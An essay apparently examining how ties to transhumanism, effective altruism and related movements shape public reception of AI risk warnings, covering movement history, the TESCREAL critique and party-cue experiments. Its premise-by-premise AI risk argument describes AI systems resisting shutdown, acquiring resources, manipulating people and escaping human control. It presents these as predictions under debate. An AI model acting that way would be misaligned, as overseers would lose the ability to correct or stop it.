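# How Ties to Transhumanism, Effective Altruism and Related Movements Affect the Reception of AI Risk Arguments

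## The movements linked to AI risk and how a link can affect a message

In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slowing development because of catastrophic risks, the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology was behind the movement and calls for AI safety, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

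Both remarks are about the people who worry about AI, not about whether advanced AI could escape human control. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of it funds and staffs AI safety work, the effort to keep advanced systems from doing great harm. EA overlaps with other movements, some of them much stranger to an outsider, and members of these movements, including EA, developed many of the early arguments that AI could destroy humanity. People who hear an AI risk message, meaning any public statement that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe up to human extinction, therefore often also hear something about who else believes it.

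### Transhumanists and extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, advocated it under that name in the mid-twentieth century, and *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of the movement's political ideas, traces its themes to British scientists between the world wars. Huxley was also a well-known eugenicist, which is one reason critics still care about the movement's ancestry. According to Farman (2022), in the *Transhumanism* entry of the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the core of the doctrine concerns the mind more than the body, and transhumanists hold that a mind reduces to information. If so, a computer could in principle hold a mind, which helps explain why people who hoped to live for centuries also talked about artificial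 minds.

Extropianism was a libertarian strand of transhumanism. Max More and Tom W. Bell, then students at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the Extropy Institute followed in 1992. Its most important product was probably a mailing list. Bostrom (2005) recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that many people first encountered transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names notable members, including the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom; Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone; the economist Robin Hanson; the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky; and Julian Assange. *A double feature on the Extropians*, which draws on the list's archive, reports that much of today's debate about AI and existential risk had already appeared on the list.

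Singularitarianism and cosmism are two smaller labels from the same intellectual circles. Singularitarians believe that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon and that this event, the Singularity, will transform everything after it. Cosmists look forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* treats cosmism as a near-synonym for extropianism, and outsiders can do the same without missing much.

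Members argued early over what the labels committed them to. In a 1997 mailing-list exchange, Bostrom described extropianism as transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism. Max More objected that its principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, and Bostrom (1997) apologised and withdrew the description. The next year Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to create a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. Worry about guilt by association therefore arose early in the organised movement, partly among its own members.

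Bostrom's later work focused more on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. From 2002, Bostrom wrote that states should coordinate against these risks, including those from advanced AI. *Cosmos-politanism* describes this as a break with most earlier transhumanists. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024 and published the bestseller *Superintelligence* in 2014. Some others in the movement disliked the change in focus. A 2015 commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, called this conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit".

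### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Yudkowsky changed his mind more sharply. In 2000 he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had dropped that assumption, and the institute had moved most of its research to what is now called alignment, the problem of making such a machine's aims fit human values. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and its published timeline records both the original goal and the reversal. MIRI now calls human extinction the default outcome and wants AI development to stop until someone solves alignment.

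The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong. From November 2006, Yudkowsky and Hanson were the main authors of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In March 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there as the first content of LessWrong, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. LessWrong's declared subject was better reasoning, but it also covered AI. An old About page from the site lists transhumanism, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and "Defeating Death" among the less mainstream ideas that the community entertains. The same page presents MIRI and effective altruism as offshoots of LessWrong. This is inaccurate, since MIRI is nine years older than the site and effective altruism has its own roots in Oxford, but it suggests that people on the site saw the groups as closely related.

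### Effective altruism, longtermism and their money

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early effective altruists cared about causes like malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and many still do. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* shows that global health and poverty clearly led the movement's own survey in 2015, and that AI risk has risen steadily as a priority since the survey first included it. Even in 2024, at least half of respondents thought each cause on the list deserved significant resources, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, so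 membership is a weak guide to what someone thinks about AI.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, grew out of effective altruism in the 2010s. (*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes similar definitions of both terms from MacAskill.) The usual argument is that most of the people who could ever live have yet to be born, and extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Longtermists therefore rank existential risks high, and many consider AI the largest of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the case for longtermism may weaken if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe fail, a consequence outsiders tend to miss. Rejecting longtermism need not weaken the case for worrying about AI, since a person who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to fear a machine that could kill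 them.

The movement's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. By July 2022 it had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in 2022 along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, and his later fraud conviction hurt the movement's reputation. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues treat the people working on AI safety as a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together, and its members work throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organisations.

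These movements also have ties to the companies that build AI. Nolan and Forlini write that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed in both the technology's promise and its capacity for harm. *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and also co-founded two organisations that warn about AI, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Because the same circle of donors has funded both building AI and warning about it, critics can easily attack it from more than one direction.

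### Who holds several of these views, and who holds one

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, a former longtermist, explains the idea in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples of "TESCREALists".

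The accuracy of that list depends on which of Torres's two definitions is used. Early in the article, Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone with a link to more than one part of it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky come close to meeting the stricter definition, because both were on the extropian mailing list and each went on to build one of the later movements or supply its ideas. MacAskill co-founded effective altruism and is a leading longtermist, and Torres also calls him an advocate of transhumanism. The evidence for Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is weaker. It consists of his signing up with a brain-preservation company, his large investment in a longevity start-up and his remark that galaxies are at risk. Torres also concedes that Altman has questioned the "branding" of longtermism.

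Many people hold one of these views without the others. Brennan observes that an effective altruist may well accept the arguments about AI but reject transhumanism and extropianism. Shared beliefs also don't predict whether someone wants to slow AI down. Brennan finds that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who for a while described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, agree that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants AI research to pause indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. People also dispute whether the risk arguments need any such premises.

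Some warnings owe little or nothing to these movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that the dominance of machines came nearer as they grew more capable. The chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a widely noticed 2014 warning by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Even establishment figures can have ties to the movements, though. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, who also appears in that chronology, founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn. Opponents rarely make these distinctions, and "doomer", a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, is applied to worried physicists and former extropians alike.

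### How a link can change the response

An association effect occurs when the groups or ideas linked with a message, rather than its content, change how people respond to it. This could happen in at least three ways, which lead to different predictions.

The most obvious effect of a link to one of these movements is distrust of the source. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, places EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Listeners who accept that description will see an organised lobby instead of the expert concern they might otherwise have seen. People who want stronger action on AI can also distrust EA. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticises the movement for growing too close to AI companies. Some discounting is reasonable, because ten organisations that depend on one funder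 and repeat the same warning provide less evidence than ten strangers who reach it independently. But a shared funder does not make the warning false, so ignoring it altogether goes too far.

A listener can also assign the message to a rival group without doubting anyone's honesty. The phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism" places effective altruists outside the nation without calling them dishonest. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the administration as casting them as the enemy. This is easier because the movement leans left, as did about 70% of respondents to its 2024 survey. Here the link works as a party cue, a signal of where one's political party stands, which people use instead of judging the content. If so, Republicans should become less receptive to the message, while Democrats should become more receptive or not change.

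A link to one of these movements can also make people suspect hidden premises or aims. Michael's remark about a dystopian ideology encourages this suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suspects effective altruists of wanting to weaken the American military, and complains that they use "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force it into submission. Torres argues that longtermists mourn the trillions who would never be born more than the eight billion who would die. Someone who believes this may hear "we must prevent extinction" as a willingness to sacrifice people now living. Williams infers that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI. This is a charge of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans or take over from them.

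The remedy depends on why the link hurts the message. A speaker with no ties to the movement may overcome distrust, and a speaker from the listener's own party may overcome group rivalry. Changing the speaker does little when listeners suspect a hidden aim, because they can suspect the new speaker too. They need an argument that clearly does not depend on that aim. A link can also raise trust among people who admire the movement, and it should have no effect on people who have never heard of it.

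### Name, messenger and framing

People arguing about the "image problem" of AI risk tend to conflate the name, the messenger and the framing, which a campaigner can change separately. The name is a label such as "effective altruism", "longtermism", "AI safety" or "doomer". The messenger is the person or organisation speaking, and a messenger effect is a change in response caused by who delivers the message. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to stress, such as extinction, cyberattacks or lost jobs, and what words to use.

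Suppose a campaign replaces a rationalist blogger who talks about extinction under the label of longtermism with a retired general who talks about cyberattacks under the label of national security, and support rises by ten points. The campaign changed the name, the messenger and the framing together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The increase could have come from dropping the rationalist connection, but it could just as well have come from the general's military background or from the fact that cyberattacks are easier to believe in than extinction.

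In practice, association effects are hard to isolate because some words both signal a link to a movement and change the message. "Existential risk" names a field with a known intellectual ancestry and also directs attention to the worst outcome. The effect of a messenger's affiliation is just as hard to isolate. A computer science professor and the head of an EA charity differ in expertise as well as affiliation, so a difference in how people respond to them would not by itself show an association effect.

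### What would show an association effect

The cleanest way to test whether a link affects a message is a randomized experiment. Everyone reads the same warning from the same speaker, but for a randomly chosen half, the biographical note adds that the speaker belongs to the effective altruism movement. The researcher then compares how many people in each half accept the warning or support a policy. Because chance decided who saw the added information, the difference between the halves is an estimate of its effect.

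A careful version of the experiment would add a third group, which reads that the speaker belongs to an unremarkable association, to test whether any added detail changes the response. It would also ask readers whether they trust the speaker, which side they think the speaker is on and what they think the speaker really wants. The answers would help distinguish distrust, group rivalry and suspicion of hidden aims, though not conclusively, since someone who dislikes a conclusion may decide afterwards that the speaker is untrustworthy.

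To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 50% to 47%, at the conventional 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly 4,400 people in each group. If a test with a few hundred readers finds no difference, it rules out little beyond a very large drop in agreement. Even a large test measures only the effect of reading a single sentence once, whereas a hostile campaign may repeat the link for months. Readers who already know the speaker's history will also have the link in mind even when the version they read doesn't mention it.

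The public argument over these movements rarely includes this kind of evidence. Histories of who was on which mailing list establish that the ties exist, and officials' attacks show that someone expects the ties to be damaging, but neither measures how audiences respond. Polls do, but a national poll taken during the September 2026 attacks has no comparison group that heard the same warnings about AI and never heard the words "effective altruism".

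## The dispute over whether AI risk arguments depend on transhumanism

A transhumanist can make an argument about AI that doesn't depend on transhumanism, but some critics doubt that AI risk arguments can be separated from it so easily. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which maps disagreements between researchers in AI ethics and in alignment, reports that some ethics researchers trace all concerns about alignment to eugenics. Some also argue that the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research.

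### Gebru and Torres on eugenics and the race to build AGI

Gebru and Torres argued for this ancestry at length in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Jaiswal (2025) sets out the steps of their answer in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

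Gebru and Torres begin their argument with Francis Galton, who founded eugenics in the nineteenth century. Galton's followers wanted people with traits they valued to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering had made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation. They argue that transhumanism connects the two waves, because first-wave eugenicists developed the idea and modern transhumanists took up the newer technology. Julian Huxley, one of the eugenicists who developed transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

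Gebru and Torres then describe the seven ideologies in the acronym and say they share four features. The ideologies have common origins and overlapping members, and they include visions of utopia or apocalypse much like those of some religions. Discriminatory attitudes are widespread among their adherents, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence. They also have considerable money and influence in the technology industry.

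Gebru and Torres read the quest for AGI as an attempt to create a superior being. They think this quest has already made existing systems unsafe, because nobody can adequately test a system that is supposed to do everything. They call hopes of an AI utopia and fears of an AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". In their view, talk of extinction lets companies pose as protectors of humanity while avoiding responsibility for products that harm people now. They argue that researchers should instead build systems with limited and well-defined purposes.

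The evidence for descent from eugenics is good for transhumanism but gets weaker for the movements later in the TESCREAL acronym. In Truthdig, Torres suggests seeing effective altruism as what happened when rationalists turned to ethics, but this leaves out its separate beginnings among Oxford philosophers. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig conversation with Torres, Gebru remarked that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism need not be transhumanist, and suggested that the urge to maximise some kind of utility unites the bundle. Torres replied that utilitarianism has been hugely influential in these circles, but that someone can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without it. That leaves no single doctrine that all seven movements require, and they are connected mostly by a shared history and many of the same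 people.

The paper is also mainly about motives. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about why companies want AGI, AGI could still be dangerous. They themselves consider the attempt to build it inherently unsafe.

### Whether people who fear AI and people who want it share one outlook

Torres argues that "doomers" imagine the same good future as accelerationists, who want to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and that the two groups differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

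*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares texts by MIRI, Andreessen and Gebru's research institute, DAIR. In these texts, the supposed allies MIRI and Andreessen seem to hold opposite views of technology. MIRI treats technological progress as likely to end in catastrophe, while Andreessen calls technology "the glory of human ambition" and the only sustainable source of economic growth.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Brennan compares the situation to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is useful for pointing out such background assumptions. But Torres wrongly treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone in it. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

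Torres faces a further difficulty. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen share an outlook but disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, that outlook can't be what leads either of them to his answer. Their answers must come instead from their beliefs about how AI systems will behave and whether engineers can control them. The shared outlook may explain why both men expect superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain) and care so much about it, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky fears it.

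### Cremer and Kemp on the "techno-utopian approach"

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a more precise charge against the study of existential risk, and they made it from inside the field. At the time, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts. Transhumanism supplies the hope of posthuman lives much better than ours. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total well-being, which makes it important to have as many of these lives as possible. Strong longtermism adds that, in some situations at least, we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

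Their best evidence is the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's 2013 typology includes extinction and also any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. If humanity lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under this definition, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

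Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree with the definition. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey measured public opinion of the definition, so the evidence supports little more than their own claim that it is "likely a rare view".

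Cremer and Kemp think most people, not just transhumanists, would agree that humanity should avoid extinction, and that many moral theories give reasons to avoid it. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity should become, and they call the present combination of the two unnecessary. If they are right, an argument that AI could cause extinction does not need the techno-utopian approach.

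In 2021 they objected that techno-utopians rarely considered stopping dangerous technologies, and they suspected that AI was an especially hard case because the utopia depends on it. That complaint is weaker now that MIRI, whose ties to transhumanism are as strong as anyone's in the field, wants AI development to stop.

*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) adopts much of this account in a broader attack on speculation about AI. The part of the attack that concerns people covers Bankman-Fried's fraud, engineers' taste for science fiction, and a 1996 message to the extropian mailing list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than Black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 without withdrawing the claim about intelligence.

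Grba also attacks the idea of superintelligence directly, arguing that researchers have no precise definition of intelligence by which to measure such a system and can't calibrate forecasts of an event without precedent. Grba sees no reason, either, why software that pursues a fixed goal should adopt domination as its purpose. These objections would count against the AI risk argument no matter who had devised it. The mailing-list message reflects on Bostrom but isn't evidence about how software pursues goals.

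### A basic AI risk argument, premise by premise

The dependence claim can be tested by writing the argument out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual reasoning in five steps. People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do. Whatever its final goal, an AI is likely to find self-preservation and extra resources useful. It may improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. It will resist correction, and by then people will be unable to regain control. With the value judgements added, a version of the argument might run like this:

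1. Developers will build AI systems that are much better than humans at planning, persuasion, engineering and other skills that bring power.
2. They will do so before anyone can reliably give such systems the goals their makers intend.
3. A system with unintended goals will tend to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal.
4. People will fail to stop it.
5. Its pursuit of those goals will kill everyone.
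6. The death of everyone would be terrible.
7. People can reduce the chance of this at a cost worth paying.

The conclusion is that people should act to reduce the chance.

Premises 1 to 5 are predictions, any of which may be false. A person can accept all five without believing that people should enhance their bodies, live forever or settle other planets, and without giving any weight to people who don't yet exist.

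Premise 1, the prediction that developers will build superhuman systems, comes closest to one of the seven ideologies. Anyone who accepts it and expects such systems fairly soon shares the central belief of singularitarianism. But that belief is a forecast, and someone can hold it while dreading the outcome. Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument also includes the rapid self-improvement that many singularitarians expect. The version above leaves it out because a system that took decades to surpass us could still escape control, although we would have longer to respond.

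The argument also does not depend on the transhumanist theory that a mind reduces to information. Grba criticises the related view that the mind is a computer, and points to evidence that intelligence and consciousness are biological. The risk argument, however, concerns only what a machine can do. A machine that can outplan the people trying to switch it off is dangerous whether or not it has experiences, and whether or not a human mind could be uploaded.

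Almost every moral view supports premise 6, that the death of everyone would be terrible. Transhumanism may be one of the few views that could weaken it. CAPAS, a Heidelberg University centre that studies ideas of apocalypse, points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk concerns threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might one day be artificial. Someone who would welcome AI as humanity's successor may not mind a takeover that would horrify others.

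Longtermism matters most for premise 7, and how much it matters depends on the odds. If each of the five predictions has an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones come true, the chance that all five do is one in 32, or about 3%. With 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 250 million expected deaths, which justifies a very large effort even without counting future people. If each prediction has only one chance in ten, the overall risk falls to one in 100,000 and the expected deaths to 80,000, and the money might do more good elsewhere. At these odds, the case for making AI a top priority depends almost entirely on the longtermist step of counting future generations. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth, which raises the expected loss to 100 billion lives.

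People have made the argument in both forms. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru recalled hearing more than ten years earlier that even a tiny chance of extinction from AI outweighed everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Brennan replies that no significant number of people worry about AI because of tiny odds, since those who worry generally expect advanced AI soon. Cremer and Kemp think this kind of reply evades the general problem with tiny probabilities, and they distrust the estimates behind it. Their distrust is reasonable, but it concerns the odds, and rejecting longtermism does not settle what the odds are.

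Some people reject longtermism but still worry about long-term risks from AI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, dismiss "longtermist abstractions" but say that they take long-term risks from highly powerful AI seriously. Torres, the best-known critic of the TESCREAL bundle, is about as gloomy about technology as many "doomers". According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

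### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting the argument because transhumanists devised it would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation into statistics. Researchers often use correlations to measure racial bias in algorithms, and Galton's opinions about race don't make their results wrong.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists several accusations about origins and motives: that Bostrom belongs to a new-age cult, that people who worry about AI are neo-Luddites who don't understand transhumanism, and that work on beneficial AI is a plot by the American financial elite to take over the world. It describes some of these as "empty attacks on character". The accusations also don't fit together well, since they portray the same people as both worshippers and enemies of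 technology.

Most of Gebru and Torres's paper makes a stronger argument, because history is proper evidence about motives. The mistake is to infer from a motive that the warning is false. Their claim that the intellectual origins of alignment research undermine its "legitimacy" is harder to judge. Those origins may well be relevant if the claim means that a small group with unusual values should not have so much influence over policy. But if it means that the research is unsound, somebody has to find the error in it.

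Swoboda and colleagues examine three popular objections to the focus on extinction from AI, none of which concerns the origins of the arguments. One objection is that people could stop a dangerous AI at several checkpoints, for instance by not building it or by switching it off. This directly challenges premise 4. They answer that a superintelligence could manipulate people and find resources without human help, so the checkpoints after its creation offer little protection. Their answer relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, because a system only somewhat more capable than its makers might be easier to stop.

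Another objection is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so we should work on those failings and need not spend much effort on AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can do both, and that we may need to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter.

The remaining objection, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, overlaps with Gebru and Torres's complaint about companies that avoid responsibility. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also cite data showing that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, though they admit that some distraction is possible. Proof of distraction would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it would not make any of the five predictions less likely to be true.

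### When origin is fair evidence

Most people will never check premise 3 themselves and will rely on someone else's word. It is then reasonable to ask who that person is, what they already believed and who pays them. Relying on leading experts is not safe either. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of modern AI, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong.

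The same question applies to their own paper, because one of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Readers can check whether a conclusion follows from numbered premises without trusting Uuk. But when the paper reports that there is no evidence for some effect, they have to trust that the authors looked hard enough, so Uuk's job becomes relevant. Readers then have reason to look for a second opinion, though his job is only a weak reason to assume that the authors are wrong.

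An argument's origin also matters when the word "catastrophe" hides a value judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. Ord's definition also covers other outcomes, including a permanent return to life without agriculture. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children in its list of existential risks. Gebru and Torres's finding is relevant to the argument here because the eugenic idea is in the text itself and affects what counts as a disaster. Anyone who rejects that idea should take the item off the list.

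What people will sacrifice to prevent a disaster can also depend on their values. Truthdig quotes Yudkowsky as saying, when asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, that enough must survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who doesn't care about reaching the stars could accept every prediction about AI and still refuse to accept that many deaths. Brennan defends Yudkowsky's related proposal for a treaty that permits military strikes on AI projects by pointing out that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945. However, governments' reasons for accepting nuclear risks have seldom included space settlement.

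Brennan is therefore too quick to say that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it" and that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Later in the same essay, Brennan says almost the reverse, that their disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The earlier statement fits the argument about extinction fairly well, while the later one fits disputes over which surviving futures would count as ruined.

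Finally, it matters who chooses which risks to study. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million by December 2021 to work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk, and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A field that pays more people to imagine how AI could kill everyone will produce more detailed accounts of AI catastrophe than of other disasters, whatever the real dangers are. Cremer and Kemp think this kind of speculation already helps AI rank above climate change, for which there is far more data. I think this complaint counts more against the ranking than against the argument about AI, because the amount of research on a danger doesn't determine whether it is real.

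### What texts leave open

Texts are good evidence of where ideas came from and which terms writers share. They show that Huxley was a eugenicist, that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes transhumanist values, and that later writers borrowed from that definition. Listing an argument's premises can also show that someone could accept a warning about AI without accepting eugenics or transhumanist values.

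A voter who knows about Galton and Bostrom may reject the warning about AI at once, even if doing so is a fallacy. According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom's two best-known papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations by May 2021, but citations are little help in judging public reaction because they come from people who write papers. An experiment is needed to find out how a link to transhumanism affects everyone else's opinion.

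## Psychology experiments on sources, groups and persuasion

Most of what psychologists know about how people react to the source of a message comes from experiments on welfare, climate change and other familiar political subjects. The researchers keep the message the same, change who supports it, and compare people's reactions. Some also test influences that a campaigner could easily mistake for an association effect, such as dislike of the remedy a warning seems to call for.

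### Party cues and policy content

The best-known experiments on group loyalty are in *Party Over Policy* (2003) by Geoffrey Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale. He chose 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare and gave each a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version was more generous than any real American programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month and stopped for good after a year and a half. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan. For the other half, Cohen swapped the percentages.

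The students tended to favour a plan when their own party supported it and oppose it when the other party did. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support. Liberals did not significantly prefer the generous plan, and conservatives did not significantly prefer the harsh one.

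Students could tell the plans apart, though. In a second study, 54 liberal students rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31 when the report didn't mention the parties. When it said that Republicans backed the generous plan or that Democrats backed the harsh one, they rated the generous plan 3.20 and the harsh one 5.00. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare shifted as much as the rest. Students in both studies said that the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government had influenced them much more than their party's position.

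Cohen's last study suggests how this happens. 49 liberal students read about a job-training programme, and about half of them also read that Democrats opposed it. Each student then wrote an editorial about the programme, believing that it would help inform public policy. Of the students who read nothing about the parties, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who knew of the Democrats' opposition wrote against it. Both groups remembered about the same number of details, so the second group had still read the description. But that group was more likely to imagine the jobs as menial or badly paid, so the party's position had changed what they thought the programme was. An AI proposal as vague as "stronger oversight" leaves readers to imagine at least as much.

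Cohen selected small samples of committed partisans. The political scientist John Bullock compared the effects of party positions and policy content in two much larger experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults. They read an article about changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and ten of its 16 paragraphs described the policy. According to Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011), reversing the parties' positions moved attitudes by 9% to 11% of the length of the scale, while switching from an expansion of benefits to a cut moved them by 21% to 28%. By the same measure, reversing the parties' positions had moved the attitudes of Cohen's students by 25% to 43%. Bullock's participants were more ordinary people than Cohen's and also had more policy detail, so the comparison doesn't show which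 of these differences weakened the effect of the parties' positions.

Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, separately tested the two usual explanations for why people follow party cues, in two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. An earlier experiment, described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), found a similar effect for taxes. Democrats supported whichever of a sales tax or an income tax their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Party cues also had less influence on a policy whose ideological meaning was obvious from the start. They also move people less on issues they already consider important, according to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking*,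 which surveyed the same respondents twice.

Ordinary news coverage may have weaker effects than experimental texts. Rasmus Skytte tested the party cues in 70 real news articles on 12,177 people and found mostly modest effects, according to Poliscidata, which summarises political science papers. Party loyalty does shift opinions outside experiments, however. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters moved towards the reforms their own parties had started.

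### Stereotypes of activists

People can also dislike a messenger who belongs to no party. Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists* summarises a five-part 2013 study by Nadia Bashir and colleagues at the University of Toronto on attitudes to environmentalists and feminists. Participants with negative stereotypes of these activists were less willing to associate with them or adopt the behaviour they promoted. The stereotypes combined eccentricity with "hostile militancy", a phrase Pacific Standard quotes from the paper.

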